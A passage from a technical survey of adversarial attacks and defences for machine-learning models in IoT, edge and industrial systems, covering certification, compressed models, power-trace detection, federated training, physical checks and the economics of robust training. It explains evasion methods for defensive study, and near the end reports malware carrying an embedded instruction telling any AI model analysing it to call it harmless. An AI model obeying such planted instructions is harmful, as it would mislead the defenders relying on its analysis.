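
Chen and colleagues report no attack on the selector itself. An attacker who knew how it worked could look for a change that fools one of the ten defences and makes the selector choose that defence. This is usually harder than fooling one model, but attackers have solved the same kind of problem for detectors.

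### A simpler network instead of a defence

Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy (2026) asked in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* whether an intrusion detector needs a defence at all. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of a well-known traffic dataset. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five and the number of features from 12 to 123, and tried three activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD.

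Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool, and networks with fewer features generally were too. This fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which the effect of many small changes grows with the number of inputs. However, networks with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30 at some budgets, probably because each of the 12 mattered more. The preferred design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

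On normal traffic, this network had an F1 score of 0.995. Attacks that could change each feature by up to half a standard deviation succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for adversarially trained networks with four layers and more than 60% for those with five. For deep networks with the other two activation functions, the success rate approached 100% despite adversarial training.

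These results do not show that a simple design is better than adversarial training. The two groups differed in depth, number of features and training, and the study did not include an adversarially trained version of the simple network, which would take little compute to train and might well have done best. The study also used only one data set.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. ReLU's slope is exactly zero for negative values, so the attack gets less information. Defensive distillation worked in a similar way until attackers used other information. If the explanation is right, perturbations from a surrogate with a smoother activation function, or a search that uses only the detector's outputs, could succeed far more often. They tested neither. The explanation may also be wrong, since image networks with ReLU are easy to attack with gradients.

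elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that a real intruder is unlikely to have the detector's gradients. They cite a review that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and consider simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical. That is a good reason not to spend much on defences against gradient attacks, but it also means that their own tests cover the less likely threat. Debicha and colleagues fooled detectors just by moving three features towards their normal averages, and nobody has shown that a shallow network with 30 features would resist that. Removing features that the sender controls and that add little to detection is still sensible, because it costs almost nothing.

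### Proof through random noise

All the robust accuracies given so far are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer for a particular input, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower limit on robust accuracy for that budget.

Randomised smoothing is the certification method that scales best to large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, whose answer is the category that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The procedure is as follows:

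1. Make 100 copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run f on the copies and note the most common category, A.
3. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many it puts in A.
4. From the count, calculate a value p that the true probability of A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return A with the certified radius R. Otherwise, return no answer.

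The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. No perturbation with an L2 size below 0.58 can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With p at 0.9 the radius is 0.32, and with p at 0.6 it is only 0.06.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The cloud moves with the input, but most of it still overlaps its old position. In the worst case, the region that f assigns to A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attacker's move. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, moving the input by 0.25 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91%, and it doesn't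 reach 50% until the input has moved by 0.58. The proof requires no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size.

The number of copies limits the radius. If 99 of 100 copies agree, p is about 0.91 and the radius is 0.34. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 0.95 at this noise level. More noise allows larger radii but makes the input harder to recognise. Engineers therefore train f on noisy inputs, but it still loses some accuracy.

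On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The proof holds however badly the denoiser works, though a bad one yields fewer and smaller certificates. Diffusion models had failed as a way of cleaning adversarial images, but that failure does not invalidate these certificates.

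### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.58 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, it allows a change of 0.0015 per value, less than half a brightness step. For a CIFAR-10 image, it allows 0.0105 per value, or about 2.7/255, a third of the usual L∞ budget. Glasses that cover 6% of the larger picture and change each value there by 0.3 produce a total L2 change of about 29, roughly 50 times the radius.

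The certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. A model that misclassifies a visitor as an enrolled person with high confidence can receive a large radius for that error, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with an answer that is both correct and certified. With these settings, there is also a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs f once to save time has no guarantee.

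At one millisecond per copy, the 100,000 copies take 100 seconds, which is too long for a system that needs a quick answer. An operator could certify a test set in advance and run far fewer copies in daily use, but would then have an estimate of how often inputs are safe instead of a proof for each input.

The noise is a problem for the building's heating model. On a scale where 0 to 1 represents −10 to 40 °C, noise of 0.25 means 12.5 °C. That much noise would make a model with a dozen inputs useless, though a model that combines thousands of readings could average much of it out. The heating model also forecasts a quantity, so the method would have to certify a range instead of a category.

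### Certificates for network traffic

Standard randomised smoothing suits network records badly because it adds equal noise to every feature, when one may be a yes-or-no value, another a packet count and a third a duration that varies from milliseconds to hours. BARS, which Kai Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, adapts the method to traffic analysis by learning how much noise each feature can take. It certified tighter limits than standard smoothing on the systems they tested. Separate limits for each feature are also more useful to an operator, who can compare them with what a sender can change.

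Decision trees allow a more direct approach because each one compares features with fixed thresholds. If a single tree classifies a flow as normal when it lasts more than 2 seconds, a flow that lasts 1.9 seconds must be lengthened by more than 0.1 seconds to pass as normal. In a forest, the smallest change that fools the model is harder to find because the thresholds of hundreds of trees interact. Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph showed in 2016 how to find it with an exact optimisation method, though this can take a long time for large forests. The analyst can add rules to the calculation, such as "packet counts are whole numbers", to exclude changes that no real traffic could produce.

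Raj and colleagues list a score called CLEVER among their certified robustness metrics, but their version doesn't certify robustness. The original CLEVER score uses a network's gradients to estimate the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example. Their version is the average distance between 100 records of the same category. It doesn't use the model, so a robust detector and a fragile one would get the same score on the same records. They acknowledge that their scores are not guarantees and propose randomised smoothing as future work.

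## Defences on small devices

Engineers can train a robust model on powerful computers, but the model may then have to run on a microcontroller, a cheap chip with its own small memory, used in products such as doorbells and thermostats. Researchers call running machine-learning models on these chips TinyML. The chip's limits rule out many defences, and compressing a model to fit can change how it responds to an attack.

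### What fits on a microcontroller

The STM32F303RC, a typical microcontroller, runs at 72 MHz. It has 256 kB of storage for its program and model, and about 40 kB of working memory. A laptop with 16 GB of working memory has about 400,000 times as much.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, ran a small image classifier on a similar chip, and their timings work out at about a quarter of a second per picture. At that speed, classifying the 100,000 noisy copies used for a randomised-smoothing certificate would take almost seven hours. Query monitoring needs too much memory. Blacklight's fingerprints take about 2 kB each, so the STM32F303RC's entire working memory would hold only 20 of them.

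Energy limits a battery-powered device even when there is time to spare. Suppose the chip draws 30 mW while it computes, and its battery holds 2,400 joules, about as much as a coin cell. If the chip classifies one picture a minute and uses no energy in between, the battery lasts about seven and a half months. A check that runs the model a second time, as feature squeezing does, halves the battery life.

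The device's owner may also be unable to change the model. Paul and Zuzak describe vendors that ship the model as a compiled program under a restrictive licence, so the owner can send it inputs and read its answers but can't see its parameters or retrain it.

Few defences suit small devices. Adversarial training adds no computation when the model runs, but only the vendor can do it. A device's owner can round the inputs or check that they are plausible. These methods need little computation but give little protection against an attacker who expects them. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested six defences on models for microcontrollers and found that training methods were the easiest to transfer to such chips. They consider input cleaning more practical on chips with hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic.

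### Rounded and pruned models

Vendors compress models to fit them on small devices. Quantisation replaces a trained model's 32-bit numbers with integers, usually 8-bit ones, which cuts its storage to a quarter. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero.

Rounding inside a network can absorb or amplify a perturbation, just as rounding a sensor reading can. If the network rounds to the nearest 0.1, a change from 1.02 to 1.04 disappears, but a change from 1.04 to 1.06 becomes a change from 1.0 to 1.1.

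Rounding also hides gradients, because the output stays flat between jumps. This can be very misleading, as Costa and Pinto's results show. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier at three levels of precision, either by searching for perturbations on each version directly or by computing them on the 32-bit version and transferring them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under these attacks.

| Attack (Costa and Pinto) | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
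|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, run on each version | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, transferred | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

AutoAttack perturbations transferred from the original model fooled the 8-bit model almost as often as they fooled the original, even though the 8-bit model looks robust when Square Attack is run on it directly. DeepFool transfers badly because it looks for the smallest change that crosses the category boundary, and rounding can easily undo a change that barely crosses it.

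Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves the decision boundary further from the data. Part of their evidence is that the boundary attack needed an average L2 change of 1.38 on the 8-bit model and 0.19 on the 32-bit one. But AutoAttack's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.17, so the 8-bit model's boundary must have been close to the data. The boundary attack probably searched less efficiently on that model.

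An attacker can fool an 8-bit model without having the 32-bit original. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 pictures to an 8-bit classifier, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on the surrogate with a budget of 8/255. The resulting images cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on the three boards they timed, though the attacker would need physical access to feed false camera signals into the device. The attack had less effect on a person-detection model, whose accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7%.

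Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered the full-precision classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as much as it lowered the quantised classifier's. This suggests that the attack does not exploit a weakness specific to quantised hardware, although they argue that it does. They also report beating earlier attacks on the 8-bit model by more than 20 percentage points, but they took the earlier figures from Costa and Pinto, who used different perturbation budgets.

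A study of brain signals avoided the problem of hidden gradients by simulating the rounding in a way that kept the gradients usable. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, compressed networks that work out from electrodes on the scalp which of four movements a person is imagining. These are the results for one network under PGD with a budget of 0.005, measured after the signals had been rescaled:

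| Version (Rehman and Shafique) | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Neither rounding nor moderate pruning made the network noticeably more robust. The most heavily pruned version lost only two points of accuracy under attack, but it was barely more accurate than guessing before the attack.

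Pruning made attacks transfer slightly less well, but the difference was too small to offer protection. Perturbations from the 32-bit network were 96.3% as effective against the half-pruned network as a direct attack, compared with 99.4% against the 8-bit version.

Compression doesn't always save time or energy. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a board far more powerful than a microcontroller, Rehman and Shafique found that the 8-bit version of this network took 2.09 times as long as the original, because part of it still ran at 32 bits and the board had to convert between formats. A second network became 26% faster and used 21% less power.

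The effect of quantisation on robustness depends on how large the perturbation is compared with the rounding steps, and on whether the attack still works when gradients are flat, so earlier findings that seem to conflict are compatible. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that ordinary quantisation made networks more vulnerable to FGSM because the perturbation grew from layer to layer, and that rounding helped only when the perturbation was small. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that quantisation could improve or reduce robustness, depending on the strength of the attack. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that it hid gradients without giving robust protection. A vendor should therefore test a compressed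 model both with direct attacks and with perturbations computed on the original model.

### A large model that teaches a small one

Adversarial training keeps most of its benefit after rounding, according to Costa and Pinto, but it can make a small model much less accurate. On their person-detection task, it lowered the 8-bit model's clean accuracy from 91.0% to 78.5%.

Robust distillation is meant to make a small model more robust. Engineers first use adversarial training on a large model, the teacher, and then train the small model, the student, to respond to altered inputs as the teacher does. Defensive distillation also uses two models, but its teacher is not especially robust.

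In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial robust distillation to models that identify which of 11 methods a radio transmitter uses to encode data. In their military example, the transmitter adds a perturbation to its signal so that an eavesdropper's model misidentifies the method.

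Both teacher and student are transformers, networks that split a signal into short pieces and calculate how much each piece should draw on every other. The table of these weights is called an attention map. Earlier methods trained the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained it to match the attention maps instead, by minimising

L(f(x′), y) + Σ ‖Tₖ − S₁‖ (for k = 1 to 3) + Σ ‖Tₖ − S₂‖ (for k = 2 to 4).

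Here x′ is a signal altered with three PGD steps, f is the student, and y is the correct label. T₁ to T₄ are the attention maps of the teacher's four layers for x′, and S₁ and S₂ are those of the student's two layers. The first term trains the student to predict the correct label, and the others train it to relate the pieces of the signal as the teacher does.

The table shows accuracy under PGD when the perturbation had a tenth of the background noise's power. The last two figures are approximate because the paper gives them as differences from other results.

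| Model (Zhang and colleagues) | Parameters | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large, adversarial training | 801,675 | 63.1% |
| Small, adversarial training | 230,699 | 50.8% |
| Small, most earlier distillation methods | 230,699 | about 53% |
| Small, attention maps | 230,699 | about 63% |

The student was about as robust as its teacher, with less than a third of the parameters. Perturbations transferred from a surrogate model did less harm than those made directly against the student, leaving 80.0% accuracy, so hidden gradients probably don't explain its robustness. But Zhang and colleagues tested only PGD and a one-step method, and a stronger attack might lower the figures.

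The experiments all ran on a graphics card, and no speed or energy figures are reported for a small device. At 8 bits per parameter, the student model would take up about 231 kB, which would just fit into the STM32F303RC's storage but leave little room for the program that runs it.

### Watching the power supply

An owner who can't retrain a closed model can still measure the electricity the chip uses. This varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing, so an input that causes unusual activity in the network may leave an unusual power trace. Paul and Zuzak's detector, AdvScan, works as follows:

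1. The owner puts a small resistor in the chip's supply line and records the voltage across it while the model computes its final layer.
2. Before the device goes into use, the owner records about 100 known normal inputs for each category and filters out most of the noise.
3. One trace per category, chosen at random, becomes the template. The correlations of the other traces with it show how much normal traces vary.
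4. When a new input arrives, AdvScan correlates its trace with the template for the category that the model has chosen.
5. A t-test gives the probability of a correlation this unusual for a normal input. If the probability is below 0.001%, AdvScan flags the input.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers with three models, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands. They altered inputs with the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and AdvScan needed no examples of these attacks in advance. Across 318,400 normal and altered inputs, it missed 40 altered ones and raised no false alarms.

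These are excellent results, but the published formula can't have produced them. With m as the mean of the n normal correlations, s as their standard deviation and r as the new correlation, the test statistic is

t = (m − r) / (s / √n).

With n = 100, a normal input one standard deviation from the mean gives t = 10, and anything beyond about 4.7 triggers an alarm, so the formula would flag nearly two thirds of normal inputs. The software may instead have divided by something like s · √(1 + 1/n), which allows for the variation in a single new measurement.

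The paper also doesn't say how many of the 318,400 inputs were normal. If half were, finding no false alarms would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.002%, or 20 in a million readings.

Paul and Zuzak's explanation of why the method works needs another control. They altered images of 0 so that the model read them as 6, and found that the activity in the final layer was far from that of a typical 0, but a genuine 6 would also produce activity far from that of a typical 0. Their comparison of power traces is more convincing because it uses the template for 6.

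AdvScan's threat model includes an attacker who knows all the model's parameters but has no physical access to the device. Paul and Zuzak also tested AdvScan against an attacker who has this knowledge, knows how the detector works and keeps shrinking the perturbation until the input is no longer flagged. In 500 attempts per attack, no input both passed the detector and fooled the model.

However, this attacker never tries to produce a normal power trace. Someone with the parameters could look for a perturbation that makes the values entering the final layer match those of a genuine image from the target category. The chip would then do almost the same calculation as for the genuine image, so the power trace should look almost the same. The attacker wouldn't need to measure power. Until someone tests such an attack, AdvScan's detection rate applies only to attackers who ignore the power trace.

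The measuring equipment is also a practical obstacle. In the tests, a signal from the chip marked when the final layer began and ended, though a closed program might not provide one. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding that part of the trace by its pattern instead, but didn't test this. The owner would also have to repeat the normal recordings after a model update, and from time to time as the hardware ages.

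AdvScan's filter keeps signals around 26.25 MHz. The version that runs entirely on the chip would have to use the chip's own converters, which take only about 5 million samples a second, too few to record such signals directly. A slow converter can capture a fast signal by shifting it to a lower frequency, but the paper doesn't describe this or say whether the detection results came from these converters or from a much faster external one.

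### On the device, at the gateway or in the cloud

Moving data to a more powerful computer can take longer than checking it on the device. AdvScan's power trace takes up 10 kB, a quarter of the STM32F303RC's working memory. Paul and Zuzak report that running the model and checking the trace on the chip takes about 2.6 milliseconds in total. Sending the trace to a second chip would raise that to 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over a slow one. They measured the processing times but calculated the transfer times.

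The check itself added about 1.6 milliseconds to a model that took 0.96 milliseconds. The same delay would hardly matter for the image classifier, which takes a quarter of a second. A device can also act on the model's answer immediately and check the trace afterwards, but then a door, for example, might open before the check raises an alarm.

The best place for a check also depends on the data. A colour picture of 96 × 96 pixels would take 2.4 seconds to send over the slow connection, so a camera needs a local check or a faster link. A temperature reading is only a few bytes, so the office building's gateway can check it and compare it with readings from other rooms. The cloud has room for larger detectors and long histories, and can compare data from different buildings.

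Paul and Zuzak's power check has to start at the device, but other checks can run elsewhere. Dang and colleagues recommend simple filtering near the devices and attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved software. They would put rate limits and anomaly screening at the gateway and use servers to track where data and models came from. They report no measurements of this arrangement's overhead.

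Checks in a single location can't detect every attack. A check on the sensor can't detect changes made later at the gateway, and an attacker who controls the gateway can switch off the checks there. If the sensor signs each reading with a secret key, the cloud can detect changes made in transit, but the signature will still be valid if somebody has warmed the sensor by hand.

### Adversarial training across many devices

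In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a server combines. This lets buildings train a model together without sharing their recordings. Federated adversarial training adds perturbations to each participant's local training:

min over θ of Σ pₖ · E[max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

The sum is over the participants. The expectation for participant k is over that participant's own data, and pₖ is the weight the server assigns to participant k.

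Adversarial training mainly adds its usual extra computation, because the updates that participants send stay the same size. For a model as small as the radio-signal student, an update at 32 bits per parameter is about 0.9 MB. That is more than 20 times the STM32F303RC's working memory, so the gateways would have to do the training. Costa and Pinto note that microcontrollers are still used only to run models.

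For more powerful devices, Minxue Tang and colleagues proposed FedProphet (2024), which trains a network a few layers at a time. They reported that it needed 80% less memory than ordinary federated adversarial training and was up to 10.8 times faster, with almost the same accuracy and robustness. In 2021, Junyuan Hong and colleagues proposed that only participants with enough computing power do adversarial training and pass its benefits on to the rest.

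Federated training also gives an attacker a way to corrupt the model. A server can discard updates that differ sharply from the others, but Dang and colleagues point out that honest updates also differ when participants have different data. For example, data from an office and a cold store would change a temperature model in different ways. This variation makes a malicious update harder to spot.

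Giulio Zizzo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a malicious participant could get past one such filter and leave the operator with a model that seemed robust but failed when the attack changed slightly. Operators should therefore test the combined model with attacks that participants didn't use in training.

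## Limiting the damage when a model is fooled

Some altered inputs will get past every defence described so far, so an engineer also has to limit the harm a fooled model can do. The model's weaknesses matter much less if a wrong forecast can make an office chilly but can't freeze its pipes. Most measures for limiting harm are older than machine learning, and they also help against broken sensors and ordinary break-ins.

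### Proving where a reading came from

Signed readings let the cloud program detect changes made at the gateway. If the signature also covers a counter, an attacker can't replay an old message, because its counter would be out of date.

This works only if the gateway passes on the individual readings. If it sends just their average, the cloud program can't check the signatures. An attacker can still steal the key from the device or warm the sensor, so the program must also check whether each reading is plausible.

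### Testing a room temperature against the heat supplied

A room's temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat escaping:

P + G = H · (T − T_out).

P is the radiator's output, G is the heat from people, equipment and sunshine, and H is the heat lost per degree of difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Suppose it is 0 °C outside at six in the morning and H is 100 watts per degree. A heat meter shows that the radiator has supplied a steady 1,840 W all night, and equipment adds about 100 W, so the room should be at 19.4 °C. An attacker who wants the building cold reports 21.9 °C, but keeping the room that warm would take 2,190 W, 250 W more than it received.

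The operator can act on this gap only if the other figures are accurate enough. A 10% error in H shifts the predicted temperature by 1.9 °C, a 100 W error in G shifts it by 1 °C, and a 2% error in the heat meter by about 0.4 °C. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(1.9² + 1² + 0.4²), or about 2.2 °C. The false reading is only 2.5 °C too high, and these errors could easily produce a gap of that size even if the reading were correct.

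The check becomes useful once the operator calibrates it. If several weeks of records reduce the error in H to 3% and the error in G to 30 W, the combined error falls to 0.75 °C, and the false reading is off by more than three times that amount. An alarm set at three times the combined error, or 2.25 °C, would still miss a shift of 2 °C. The calibration also relies on the sensor's past readings, so an attacker who was already falsifying them during those weeks would have distorted H as well.

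A second check measures how fast the temperature changes. Suppose it takes 2 million joules to warm the room and its contents by one degree, and the radiator can deliver at most 3,000 W. At 19.4 °C the room loses 1,940 W, which leaves at most 1,160 W to warm it, enough for about 0.35 °C in ten minutes. A jump of 2.5 °C in that time means the reading is false or something has warmed only the sensor. In either case the reading shouldn't control the valve. An attacker who adds 0.1 °C an hour would pass this check, and only the heat balance could reveal the shift.

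A room's temperature can also differ from the prediction for innocent reasons. An open window makes the room colder, while a crowd or strong sunshine makes it warmer. A reading that is warmer than predicted is therefore suspicious in an empty room before dawn but not in a sunny meeting room at noon.

An attacker who can also falsify the heat meter's readings could report 2,090 W instead of 1,840 W, and the figures would agree again. The meter's data should therefore reach the cloud by a different route than the room temperature data.

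### Where physical checks and extra sensors fail

Detectors that learn a plant's normal behaviour from data may never learn its physics. In 2020 Alessandro Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer tested four published detectors for industrial plants with invented sensor patterns that broke physical relationships between the readings, and three were vulnerable to a wide range of these patterns. An engineer who writes the heat balance as an equation at least knows which relationship the program checks.

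Even when the equation is correct, an attacker can do some damage without raising an alarm. In 2016, David Urbina and colleagues proposed measuring how much, for a given rate of false alarms. By that measure, the calibrated check above limits a patient attacker to a shift of about 2.2 °C.

Extra sensors can limit the damage further. If a program takes the middle value of three thermometers, one false reading can't move the result outside the range of the other two. But if all three report through one gateway, an attacker who takes it over can falsify every reading. Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool at once, but in 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects, including a traffic cone, whose shape hid them from a self-driving system's camera and laser scanner at the same time. They reported success rates above 90%, and in simulation the car hit the object every time.

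The way a program combines its sensors can also create a weakness. In 2020, Junjie Shen and colleagues studied a system that worked out a car's position from satellite signals, a laser scanner and motion sensors, giving more weight to whichever source seemed most certain. When the other sources were briefly uncertain, false satellite signals dominated the result and the error grew quickly. In tests on recorded drives, the attack would have pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of cases. An operator may therefore gain more from a second sensor by treating disagreement between the two as an alarm than by blending their readings.

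### Limits that the model can't override

A simple controller can limit the effect of a model's commands. Suppose a fixed rule based on the outdoor temperature sets a building's heating at 50 kW, and the controller keeps the model's setting between 40 and 60 kW. Even if an attacker completely controls the forecast, the building gets at least 40 kW, or 80% of the heat set by the rule. If it is 0 °C outside and 50 kW would keep the rooms at 21 °C, they cool to about 17 °C at 40 kW. A separate thermostat on the pipes could open the valve near freezing, regardless of the cloud program's commands.

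These limits hold for a perturbation of any size, and setting them requires no knowledge of the attack. They also cap the model's savings at 20%, even when its forecast is right. The controller needs its own sensor, because a controller that reads temperatures from the gateway can be fooled along with the model. It also needs a safe fallback for when a check fails. Dang and colleagues recommend rollback or fallback policies for safety-critical systems, and for heating the fallback could be the fixed rule.

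Attackers can also target a separate controller. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, cite the Triton malware, which targeted the safety systems of an industrial plant and became public in 2017. The attackers could reach the safety controllers over the network, and someone had left a physical switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. A limit that staff can change only at the device is harder to remove remotely.

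Limits don't help when the harmful action is also a normal one. The camera's model has to open the entrance for employees, and no range of permitted values separates an employee from an intruder. The operator can require a card as well as a face, or have a guard confirm entry to the most sensitive rooms. Confirmation works best for rare actions with serious consequences, because a guard who approves 500 entries a day will soon approve them without looking. The guard also needs independent evidence, such as the enrolled person's photograph beside the live picture, because a screen that shows only "match: 98%" repeats the fooled model's answer.

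### How often attackers use adversarial examples

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

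Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the phishing detector that faced the evasive pages also described in NIST's taxonomy. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, contestants had to get past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so an attack that uses few queries can still take many hours of work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost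 in money, and none counted human effort.

Attackers rarely face a model on its own. Facebook's spam filter, for instance, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference.

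elShehaby and Matrawy make the same case for intrusion detection in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), and add that earlier reviews overlooked models that keep changing through retraining. In their 2026 study, they note that outsiders normally can't query such a detector.

The main objection is that attackers don't need gradients to make adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Gmail's malware scanner, which uses a small model to identify each file's type and send the file to a suitable detector. Changing 13 bytes fooled this model in 90% of cases, so malware could go to the wrong detector. The study used gradients to choose the bytes, but suggests that a real attacker could try random changes and keep the best. The attack also weakens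 the argument for layered defenses, because the fooled model decided which later checks a file would face.

Cost doesn't always favour the defender either. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues typically needed 20 queries or fewer, which would cost about three cents at the prices Feng and colleagues quoted for cloud services. An attacker who wants the cheapest method might well choose this one, at least when any wrong label will do.

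Surveys of practitioners suggest that attacks happen but are uncommon. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in interviews with people who build them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a larger questionnaire study, concluded that such incidents are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it cites another source for this and gives no count.

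The documented cases involve fraud and malware, and the methods are crude. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists a fraud in China in which criminals turned photographs of faces into videos and fed them to a tax service's identity check through manipulated phones. They issued false invoices worth about $77 million. Phishers have also changed a brand's logo to capitals or a different font, which can confuse a detector that compares logos. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing a written instruction for any AI model examining it to report that it was harmless. The instruction didn't fool the models Check Point tried.

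Major industrial attacks have not needed adversarial examples. Chigullapally and colleagues describe Stuxnet, which took over the controllers of uranium centrifuges, and the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the US. As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a computed perturbation being used against a building, factory or power grid.

That absence is weak evidence, because a successful evasion attack is logged as "normal". Even an investigator who finds an altered file can't easily tell whether the attacker computed gradients, tried random changes or edited it by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

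### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the frequency of attacks into a spending rule. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the robust model pays off if

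cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z.

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this simplifies to z < p · A. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. At those rates, if a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, adversarial training reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than about 15% of all inputs. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about one attack in 5,800 inputs.

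Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models now, except where attacks are much more costly than ordinary errors, as when a fraudster moves borrowed money beyond the reach of the courts. They estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That looks too high, since seven-step PGD training takes only about eight times as much. For small models like the building's, the loss of accuracy is a bigger drawback than the extra computation.

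Under this rule, the measures around a model also affect the value of robust training. Heat limits reduce cₐ for the heating model, so robust training probably wouldn't be worthwhile there. Physical checks are easier to justify because they also find broken thermometers. The entry camera has a higher cₐ, and anyone can stand in front of it, so a second form of identification should come first, and a more robust model might be worthwhile after that.

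Apruzzese and colleagues add that defences can be worth having even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A trained detector that fails against experts may therefore still be useful, as long as the operator doesn't rely on it to stop them.

### Defences that get in each other's way

An operator who combines defences can't assume that their benefits add up. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies defences in many combinations and measures the results. The researchers began with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code and others no longer ran or didn't fit. They tested 11 defences in about 700 combinations, all on CIFAR-10 with one small network. The defences covered aims besides robustness, such as privacy and watermarking, which hides a mark in a model so that its owner can prove theft.

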